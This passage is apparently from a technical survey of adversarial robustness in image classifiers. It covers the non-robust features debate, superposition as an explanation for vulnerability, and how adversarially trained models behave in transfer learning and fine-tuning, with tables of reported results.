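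A network trained on this set with standard training classified about 85% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy was about 48% at an l_2 budget of 0.25 and about 22% at 0.5. A network trained the same way on the original images scored about 4% and 0%. Changing the data therefore made the network somewhat robust without adversarial training.

The second set was the reverse. For each image, they chose a target class, used PGD to find a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and labelled the altered image with it. Nearly every label would look wrong to a person, because a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

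| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed, target chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed, target always the next class in the list | 43.7% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the random version, the perturbations might have slightly strengthened some robust features of the target, which could account for part of the 63.3%. The last row is harder to explain this way. The class after "dog" is "frog", so a network that relied on the visible animal would label every dog in the test set a frog. The 43.7% must come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

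This could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with perturbations made on the original network.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in the journal *Distill* in 2019 that some adversarial examples contain no such features. He built an attack that fools one network without changing the predictions of independently trained networks. A new network trained on the relabelled images learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. In a second counterexample, he trained a network to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and some wrong labels in the training set. The network had adversarial examples even though no subtle pattern predicts the colour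 in this task.

Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the perturbations a standard attack finds often contain useful features. Nakkiran's attack had to search specifically for perturbations that do not transfer, so the two results are compatible.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues questioned how useful non-robust features are. They tested them in methods that learn from images without labels, such as diffusion models and contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered views of the same picture. Non-robust features helped little in these methods, while robust ones remained useful. They described non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. They also found that encoders trained in the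 ordinary way on robust features were largely not robust under AutoAttack, so the robustness figures for the first dataset may be too high. These results do not undermine the evidence that classifiers use non-robust features.

### Whether people respond to the same signals

People can sometimes recognise "non-robust" features, although a single perturbation usually looks like noise to them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that many networks produced for the same image, and recognisable shapes appeared. In untargeted attacks, the shapes tended to cover parts of the original object, and in targeted attacks they tended to resemble the target class.

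In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs with perturbations of up to 32/255 that fooled a group of networks. They showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more errors on these photographs than on ones with the same perturbation added upside down. The upside-down version was a control, because any added noise could make a picture harder to recognise in so short a time.

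In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one photograph without a time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels out of 255. The effect was a slight bias in a forced choice, and nobody mistook the picture for a cat. People therefore seem to detect some of the patterns that mislead networks but give them very little weight. This is evidence that the perturbations contain real information about the target class, although it does not explain why networks give that information so much weight.

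### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues consider the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images no one would ever photograph. For "cat", this set includes every possible 32 × 32 image to which the network gives a cat probability above 0.9. They propose that the set extends in almost every direction of image space, so any image lies close to it.

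To sample the set, they start from an image of random pixels and follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class. They keep the pixel values between 0 and 1 and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples span with the participation ratio:

(λ_1 + … + λ_n)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_n²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal axes. The ratio is n if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18 = 2. A second measure estimates the dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, but it gives only a lower bound for sets of very high dimension.

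| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | About 10 | About 20 |
| Assigned to it by a standard network | About 3,060 of 3,072 | At least 500 |
| Assigned to it by the most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 or more |

For CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, even a meaningless string of letters had a set of matching images about as large as that of "a photo of a bedroom", with a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528.

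To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The squared difference between two independent random pixel values averages 1/6, and the ellipsoid cannot close this gap in the D − d directions in which it does not extend. The second term is the distance left over when the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 510 for d = 10 and only 2 for d = 3,060. In the researchers' simulation, the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

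They tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%. In the more robust networks, the sets had lower dimension and random images lay further from them. The average squared distance rose from almost zero to about 600. A smaller test on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

The correlations are clear, but they do not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Nobody changed the dimension while holding everything else fixed, and adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise robustness by separate routes. The sampling method could also create some of the correlation. If a short step from random noise is enough to produce a confident "cat" classification, the samples stay close to the original noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. The network's fragility would then cause the high participation ratio.

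The confidence threshold may also exaggerate the difference. Standard networks often classify test images with at least 95% confidence, whereas robust networks have about 60% to 70% confidence in images they classify correctly. A 90% threshold therefore requires images that robust networks classify with unusually high confidence.

These distances are also much larger than the attacks. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared l_2 length of about 3, compared with the 600 above, yet the best networks still fail on more than a quarter of test images under perturbations of this size. The distance from noise to a confident "cat" is evidently a poor guide to the distance from a photograph to the nearest input that a network misclassifies. A better test of cause would be to train networks to shrink these sets without showing them any adversarial examples, then measure their robustness.

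### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks could be vulnerable because of how they store features. The idea assumes that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also changes the values the network computes for others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate whichever combination does the most damage.

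A small example shows how. Suppose an input contains amounts x_1, x_2 and x_3 of three features, and the correct label is the feature with the largest amount. A layer with only two dimensions stores them along the directions

v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0, 1), v_3 = (0.8, −0.6)

The layer's activation is h = x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + x_3 v_3, and the score for each feature is the dot product of h with its direction. The scores are therefore

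z_1 = x_1 + 0.8 x_3

z_2 = x_2 − 0.6 x_3

z_3 = 0.8 x_1 − 0.6 x_2 + x_3

Whenever the third feature is absent, the layer gives the right answer. Adding a little of it changes the result.

| Amounts of the features | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1 | 2 |

The third feature is far too weak to be the correct answer, but it raises the first score and lowers the second. If the three directions were at right angles, the attacker could reach label 1 only by making x_1 larger than x_2, which would also change the correct label.

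*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) derives the best perturbation for a network of this kind. To move the prediction from label j to label k within an l_2 budget, the attacker should change each feature i in proportion to v_i · (v_k − v_j). In the example, the feature changes that move the prediction from label 2 to label 1 are in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.4, so the irrelevant third feature changes most.

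The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. If the three directions are 120° apart, each score equals 1.5 times its own feature's amount minus half the sum of all three features. That sum is the same for every score, so the largest feature always gets the highest score. The layer still packs three features into two dimensions, but an attacker cannot exploit the interference in this task.

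### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Features that are rarely active are easier to pack together, so the researchers increased superposition by making the features rarer. Vulnerability rose as superposition increased, apart from a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition, and the average interference between features in their example was about half as large.

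In ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a way to set superposition directly in such a network. They estimated superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoder rebuilt the activations of more robust classifiers with less error, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They say they can think of no other cause, but robust classifiers may discard fine detail, which could make their activations simpler and easier to rebuild even if superposition stayed the same.

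In the classifier's last stage, PGD examples activated about 351 of the autoencoder's features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. An attack that works through interference should cause this kind of increase, but FGSM examples activated only 128 features.

Stevinson and colleagues tested more specific predictions on a synthetic task like the worked example. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the theoretically best ones (1 means the same direction). With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.92. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples.

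Attacks transferred between networks when the networks arranged features similarly, which depended on the data. When the input features varied independently, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred together in a fixed pattern, all the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

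For photographs, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used each class's direction in that layer to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Strong weight decay, which pushes a network to use fewer dimensions, had an effect similar to narrowing the layer.

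The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because ten scores computed from two numbers have to move together, whatever the reason an attack succeeds. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of 58.7%. The correlation of 0.16 is more relevant to ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which have more than enough dimensions for ten classes, and it suggests that interference between the classes explains little about attacks on them. Interference between features in earlier layers might explain more, but Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results on this.

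In December 2025 Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reported that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. They also use a sparse autoencoder, but they measure how evenly the activity is spread over its features. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

and superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activity and three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, the values of superposition would be 2 and 1.3.

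On simple tasks, adversarially trained networks with ample capacity became more robust while F increased, but F decreased on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The pattern appeared in several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, and on datasets from MNIST to CIFAR-10.

This shows that less superposition does not always mean more robustness. Interference could still be a cause, because the same amount of superposition allows different arrangements of features. In the three-feature example, both layers store three features in two dimensions, but only the one with directions 120° apart is safe. Gorton and Lewis likewise found that some robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. A network with spare capacity could learn more features and still keep harmful interference low. Neither measure tests this directly, since that would require knowing which features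 interfere with the decision between two classes.

### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these explanations can be true at once because most of them answer different questions. Near-linearity along the gradient explains how thousands of tiny changes add up and why a single gradient step can find them. Shared patterns in the data explain why the same direction works on different networks. Superposition describes how a change to one feature can affect the score of an unrelated class. The high-dimension explanation may describe the resulting vulnerability more than it identifies a separate cause.

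Superposition is not necessary for adversarial examples, though Gorton and Lewis suggest it may be their primary cause. FGSM also produced them against Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression for telling 3s from 7s, which has a single direction and no hidden features to pack. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition can be sufficient for vulnerability. Useful patterns in the data are not necessary either, since random networks are vulnerable without having learned any.

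Researchers disagree about where the fragility of a learned feature comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the photographs, and argue that a network that ignores fragile patterns gives up information about the label. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with the decision. If so, a network with enough room to keep its features apart could be robust without losing accuracy. Extra room would not help on Ilyas and colleagues' account, because the fragile patterns would still help the network predict the label. Gorton and Lewis offer an intermediate reading of the relabelling experiment, in which the perturbations work by activating interfering combinations of useful features. To settle the matter, researchers would need to control interference in a full-sized image classifier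 without changing its training data.

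## Using a robust model for transfer learning

Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task, typically ImageNet classification, for another task that has fewer labelled images. A robust model may be a better or worse starting point than a standard one, because standard models rely partly on patterns that robust models ignore. Someone who starts from a robust model may want higher clean accuracy on the new task, or a new model that is also robust. These aims call for different methods, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

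### Frozen features or a new starting point

In fixed-feature transfer, the designer replaces the network's last layer and trains only the new one. The other layers stay frozen and turn each image into a list of activations, called its features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so a task with 100 classes needs 204,900 new weights, compared with about 25 million in the whole network. In full-network transfer, training updates every weight, starting from the pretrained values. This takes more computation but usually gives higher accuracy.

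Fixed-feature transfer is the more direct test of what a network learned from ImageNet. Full-network training can change features that do not suit the new task, so the choice of pretrained network tends to matter less.

### Clean accuracy on twelve tasks

Kornblith and colleagues had found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also transfer better. This suggested that robust models would transfer badly, because they are less accurate on ImageNet. For example, a ResNet-50 trained to resist l_2 perturbations of up to 3 classifies 62.83% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 75.80% for the standard version. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this expectation on twelve datasets in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 with the min-max objective, each at perturbation budgets from 0.01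 to 5.

Trying many budgets gives robust models more chances to score well by luck. The researchers therefore used one set of random seeds to choose the best budget and another to measure accuracy, averaging ten runs. The table gives clean accuracy for the best standard and the best robust model on each dataset.

| Dataset | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | Full network: standard | Full network: robust |
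|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
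| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |

With fixed features, the robust model was more accurate than the standard model on every dataset, and it made about three-quarters fewer errors on CIFAR-10. On Flowers, Pets and Textures, the difference was at most 0.22 percentage points. Training the full network shrank most of the gains. The two models then differed by less than 0.2 points on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets, and the standard model was slightly more accurate on two of them. The robust model cut the error rate by a large fraction only on the two CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the error rate fell from 2.28% to 1.30%, a drop of about 43%.

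Salman and colleagues also used their models as the starting point for systems that locate objects or trace their outlines. In each task, starting from the best robust model gave better results than starting from the standard ResNet-50. On one detection task, however, a slightly different standard ResNet-50, for which the software's settings had been tuned, scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust model.

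### Choosing epsilon for the new images

The best budget varied widely between datasets. Salman and colleagues give it as 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly ten times smaller for the others, although with fixed features, 3 was also best for CIFAR-100 in their full results. They suggest that the right budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. For example, two classes of otherwise black images might differ in one pixel, which has the value 0 in one class and δ in the other. A standard model could separate the classes however small δ is, but a model trained to ignore changes of length epsilon would have learned to ignore the difference if δ is smaller than epsilon.

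Image size matters for the same reason. Researchers enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to about 224 × 224 to use them with an ImageNet network. Each original pixel then covers about 49 pixels, so the l_2 distance between two images grows about sevenfold. Classes that were close together are then far apart relative to epsilon, and the enlarged images have no fine detail that a robust model would fail to detect.

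To test this, the researchers shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and then scaled them back up. The results for a ResNet-50 with fixed features show how the best perturbation budget changed.

| Images | Standard | epsilon = 0.05 | epsilon = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 83.78% | 94.77% |
| Food, original | 65.49% | 65.95% | 58.90% |
| Food, reduced to 32 × 32 | 36.46% | 39.85% | 46.45% |
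| Pets, original | 90.92% | 91.16% | 82.54% |
| Pets, reduced to 32 × 32 | 53.98% | 53.57% | 69.43% |

Training with a perturbation budget of 3 lowered the network's accuracy by more than six points on the original food photographs but raised it by ten on the reduced ones. Salman and colleagues do not consider the test conclusive, because resolution is only a rough proxy for how fine the differences between classes are. Still, the test suggests that the large gains on CIFAR may have as much to do with blurry images as with transfer in general. A standard ImageNet network depends on fine detail that CIFAR's small images lack even when enlarged, while a robust network has learned to classify images without it.

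### Whether robustness deserves the credit

The detailed results give another reason for caution. All the best robust results with fixed features came from the widest network, whose standard version performed unexpectedly poorly. Training that network with a perturbation budget of 0.01 raised its accuracy from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10, from 35.74% to 43.76% on Aircraft and from 65.04% to 69.26% on Food. Spread over a whole photograph, a perturbation of length 0.01 changes each value by less than a hundredth of a grey level. The same budget made little difference to the network half as wide, whose CIFAR-10 accuracy went from 81.31% to 80.98%. The two versions of the widest network therefore probably differ in something other than robustness.

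The ordinary ResNet-50 gives a cleaner comparison. With fixed features, its best robust version beat the standard one by 15 points on CIFAR-10, 21 on CIFAR-100, 4.6 on Aircraft and 2.8 on Cars. On Food, SUN397, Caltech-256, Flowers and Pets, the gain was below half a point, even with the perturbation budget chosen after seeing the results. With full-network training, the gain was 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and at most 1.1 on any other dataset. The benefit for low-resolution images is well supported, but much of the broader benefit in the main table may come from a single pair of networks. The same standard network also weakens Salman and colleagues' finding that wider networks transfer better only if they are robust.

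Salman and colleagues explain their results by proposing that robustness helps transfer while the accompanying loss of ImageNet accuracy harms it. If so, accuracy should still predict transfer among equally robust models. They trained six other architectures at a budget of 3, with ImageNet accuracies from 41.03% to 66.12%. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after full-network transfer, compared with 79% for the standard versions. But across the seven datasets tested this way, the relationship was tighter for robust models than for standard ones on three and looser on four. The most accurate robust model trained at this budget reached 98.67% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.84% for its standard version, but only 91.85% on Pets, compared with 94.55%.

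*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera and colleagues, 2020) reached similar conclusions and found the advantage especially useful when the new task has few training images. This is plausible because a small dataset gives training less opportunity to replace unsuitable features. Researchers disagree about why a robust model's features would be better. Deng and colleagues (2021) argue from a simplified mathematical model that adversarial training on the first task can produce a better representation for the second. Xu and colleagues (2022) credit regularisation (constraints that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely) rather than robustness itself. If they are right, a constraint that needs less computation could bring the same benefit.

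Some constraints work better than others. Salman and colleagues compared their robust models with models trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in artistic styles, a method that discourages a network from relying on texture. The robust models transferred better on every dataset in the comparison. Repainting is only one alternative, so the experiment does not rule out Xu and colleagues' explanation.

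AdvProp, a training method from 2019, uses adversarial examples to raise accuracy on clean images in the original task. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so AdvProp keeps separate statistics for the two and uses only the clean-image statistics after training. This lets the network learn from adversarial images without distorting how it processes clean ones. Robust pretraining instead sacrifices ImageNet accuracy with the aim of raising accuracy on other tasks.

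### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on a new task, can erase a model's robustness, because the ordinary loss does not reward keeping it. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, measured how much remains. They tested 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, rather than adversarial perturbations, and measured the share of performance a model loses when the images are corrupted.

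In the first experiment, the pretrained network was frozen and only the parts that detect objects were trained. Noise reduced the performance of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 36%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on artificially altered images lost 16%, which shows that much of its robustness carried over. A Swin transformer, which processes an image at several resolutions, lost 18% without pretraining on altered images.

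When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned all the weights, the specially pretrained ResNets kept some advantage over the ordinary one in object detection and semantic segmentation, but Swin lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust of the group. They suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights more easily than robustness from the architecture. They compared only two architectures, so this explanation needs testing on more.

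Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. The model with a budget of 0.1 had lost the smallest share of its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, but it lost the largest share after fine-tuning for detection and scene labelling. They conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness transfer.

Their results are more mixed than that. On the new tasks, the models with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their performance when images were corrupted, but they also performed worse on clean images. A smaller relative loss doesn't necessarily make a model better. A model that falls from 40 to 24 loses 40%, and one that falls from 30 to 21 loses 30%, but the first still performs better on corrupted images. The experiment shows that a model's ranking on corrupted ImageNet images is a poor guide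 to its ranking after fine-tuning. It doesn't show how much resistance to adversarial perturbations survives fine-tuning.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) reports that other researchers have found that some of a robust model's resistance to adversarial examples survives ordinary fine-tuning, but that high robustness on the new task requires adversarial training on that task too. Fine-tuning with adversarial training is called adversarial or robust fine-tuning.

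### Raising the budget gradually

Nearly all widely used pretrained models are non-robust, because robust pretraining takes a lot of compute. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial fine-tuning on six such models and five datasets, with l_infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

The usual procedure, which applies the full perturbation budget from the first epoch, often failed. A standard Swin transformer fine-tuned on Aircraft at 4/255 reached a clean accuracy of only 7.7%. The cause seemed to be a delay in learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch, but at 4/255 it began to rise only around epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy (correlation above 90%).

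Ngnawé and colleagues' solution is to let the model learn the task first. They train with a budget of zero until epoch 12, raise it in a straight line until epoch 37, and hold it at the target for the remaining epochs. In epoch t of the middle phase, the budget is

epsilon(t) = epsilon × (t − 12) / (37 − 12)

With a target of 4/255, the budget in epoch 25 is therefore about 2.1/255. The gradual rise matters because switching suddenly from zero to the full budget usually made accuracy collapse, and drawing a random budget for each epoch often failed too. A steady rise throughout training worked almost as well as the three-phase schedule.

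The table shows results for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy.

| Pretraining | Budget during fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed | 7.6%, 4.5% | 83.3%, 61.5% | 69.6%, 43.2% |
| Standard | Gradual | 78.4%, 38.0% | 89.4%, 61.5% | 88.9%, 57.7% |
| Robust | Fixed | 78.3%, 62.0% | 85.2%, 67.1% | 86.1%, 68.4% |
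| Robust | Gradual | 80.2%, 49.7% | 87.9%, 66.9% | 88.4%, 63.9% |

For a standard model, the gradual schedule prevents the failure on Aircraft and greatly improves results on Cars. For a robust model, it raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness, so the fixed budget is better when robustness is the main goal. Robust pretraining with a fixed budget gives the highest robust accuracy in all three columns. It beats the best standard result by 24 points on Aircraft and by about six on Caltech-256.

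Broad pretraining can make up for the lack of robust pretraining on some tasks, although earlier researchers had called robust pretraining indispensable. A ConvNeXt pretrained non-robustly to match images with captions, as CLIP was, reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy on Cars with the gradual schedule, better than either robust ConvNeXt. But on Aircraft and Caltech-256, its robust accuracy was more than ten points below that of the robust model with a fixed budget.

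Ngnawé and colleagues propose comparing whole trade-offs by "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. A model with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 30% at budgets of 0, 2/255 and 4/255 would score about 57.5%. Their schedule improved this average for every standard model on every dataset, at both target budgets. However, the measure favours methods that raise clean accuracy. With a target of 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy at that target in nine of the 30 combinations.

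The absolute robustness figures are probably too high. Most come from ten steps of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and Croce and Hein showed earlier that a better loss can lower measured accuracy by several points. The researchers also chose the schedule's two turning points by looking at Swin on Aircraft, one of the combinations they reported. A version that starts raising the budget when validation accuracy stops improving avoids this and did nearly as well there, with 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy compared with 73.8% and 32.0%.

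### Faster attacks and fewer trainable weights

Adversarial fine-tuning is slow even with a good starting point. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Caltech-256 for 40 epochs on one GPU. Training the full network took 2.26 hours on ordinary images and 13.50 hours on seven-step PGD examples. Training only the last layer took 0.71 hours on ordinary images and 11.98 hours on PGD examples. Freezing the other layers saves little time in adversarial training because computing the attack still requires backpropagating through the whole network to the pixels.

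Zhao and Bagchi replaced PGD with FGSM for adversarial training, starting from models that were already robust. Catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness that FGSM can cause when training from scratch, did not occur at perturbation budgets of 4/255 or 8/255, even without a random start. It did occur at larger budgets when they trained all the weights, and at 16/255 robustness was ten points lower with FGSM than with PGD. When they trained only the last layer, it did not occur even at 32/255.

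For Swin, FGSM took about a quarter of the time. Robust accuracy averaged 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, while clean accuracy was slightly higher. Differences were similarly small under AutoAttack, which Zhao and Bagchi used on two datasets, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. However, they showed the collapse on a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and the stability on transformers, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the starting point. Their main figures also use the epoch with the best test-set robustness, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they would in practice.

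The choice of weights to train mattered far more than the choice of attack. The results below are for Swin with PGD at 8/255, again with clean accuracy first.

| Weights trained | Dogs | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.3%, 24.5% | 76.3%, 50.2% | 91.5%, 60.1% |
| Last layer only | 88.0%, 34.2% | 85.8%, 53.4% | 85.5%, 35.2% |
| Last layer and biases (the constants added in each layer) | 86.2%, 37.2% | 83.5%, 57.4% | 90.0%, 52.7% |
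| Last layer and small added layers (adapters) | 85.0%, 36.8% | 83.2%, 57.8% | 92.1%, 58.9% |

ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so a robust ImageNet model already has suitable features for the Dogs dataset, and training all of its weights damages them. CIFAR-10 images look different from ImageNet photographs, so more of the model has to be trained. Adapters were a good compromise on all three datasets.

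Another method, robust linear initialisation (RoLI), trains the last layer adversarially before training all the weights. This reduces the damage that a randomly initialised last layer would do to the features early in training. On Dogs at 4/255, RoLI with PGD in both stages reached 64.6% robust accuracy, compared with 39.3% for ordinary full-network training. But training the last layer alone reached 69.0%, so the second stage lowered robust accuracy on this dataset.

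### Learning a new task from examples in the input

A model that needed no new training would avoid these drawbacks. With in-context learning, a transformer works out a task from labelled examples, called demonstrations, that it receives together with the input it has to classify. Its weights do not change. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, asks whether adversarial pretraining on many tasks can make such a model robust on unseen tasks, even when all the demonstrations are clean.

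Kumano answers with a proof for a simple family of tasks. Each input is

x = y × U a

where the label y is +1 or −1, and a is a list of d features drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. All tasks share μ and Σ, but each has its own randomly chosen rotation or reflection U. The model therefore has to infer from the demonstrations which directions in the input carry the label. An attacker may add any l_2 perturbation up to a fixed length to the input being classified.

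For a known U, the most robust classifier takes the sign of w · x, with

w = U (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

where I is the identity matrix. The number τ is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose there are two independent features. The first has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, their weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.3/0.01 = 30, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the weak but very consistent second feature. A budget of 0.58 corresponds to τ = 1, and the weights become 1/2 = 0.5 and 0.3/1.01 ≈ 0.3. The robust classifier relies more on the strong feature, as in Tsipras and colleagues' model of the accuracy trade-off.

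A transformer can imitate this classifier for every U if it has enough layers. Kumano shows that it is sufficient to have as many layers as there are different variances among the features that help to predict the label, which is two in the example. After adversarial pretraining on T tasks, with N demonstrations per task, the model's robust error exceeds the lowest possible one by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as

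1/√T + 1/N

apart from constant factors. Standard pretraining leaves a fixed gap whenever there are at least two such variances, however many tasks and demonstrations the model receives.

In transfer learning too, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. Robust prediction also needs a number of demonstrations that grows with √d to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, whereas ordinary prediction can need only one to come equally close.

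The proof covers only linear transformers, which leave out the softmax function that real transformers use to decide how strongly one part of the input influences another. It also assumes normally distributed features with the same mean and covariance in every task, so the unseen tasks differ only in their rotation or reflection. An earlier result by Kumano and colleagues covered only a single layer and did not directly guarantee robust accuracy.

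Kumano also tried six-layer transformers with softmax on two-class photo classification tasks, using classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%. This is almost no useful robustness, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack when the two classes are equally common. Kumano acknowledges that nobody knows how well the approach would work at the scale of today's pretraining.

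### When robust pretraining is worth its cost

If only clean accuracy matters, a robust model is worth trying when the new images are small or blurry, especially if only the last layer will be trained. An l_2 budget of 1 to 3 is a sensible start. For sharp photographs with fine differences between classes, the budget should be 0.1 or less, and a standard model may do just as well. Salman and colleagues have published their networks, so a designer can compare several budgets on a validation set with little computation beyond fine-tuning.

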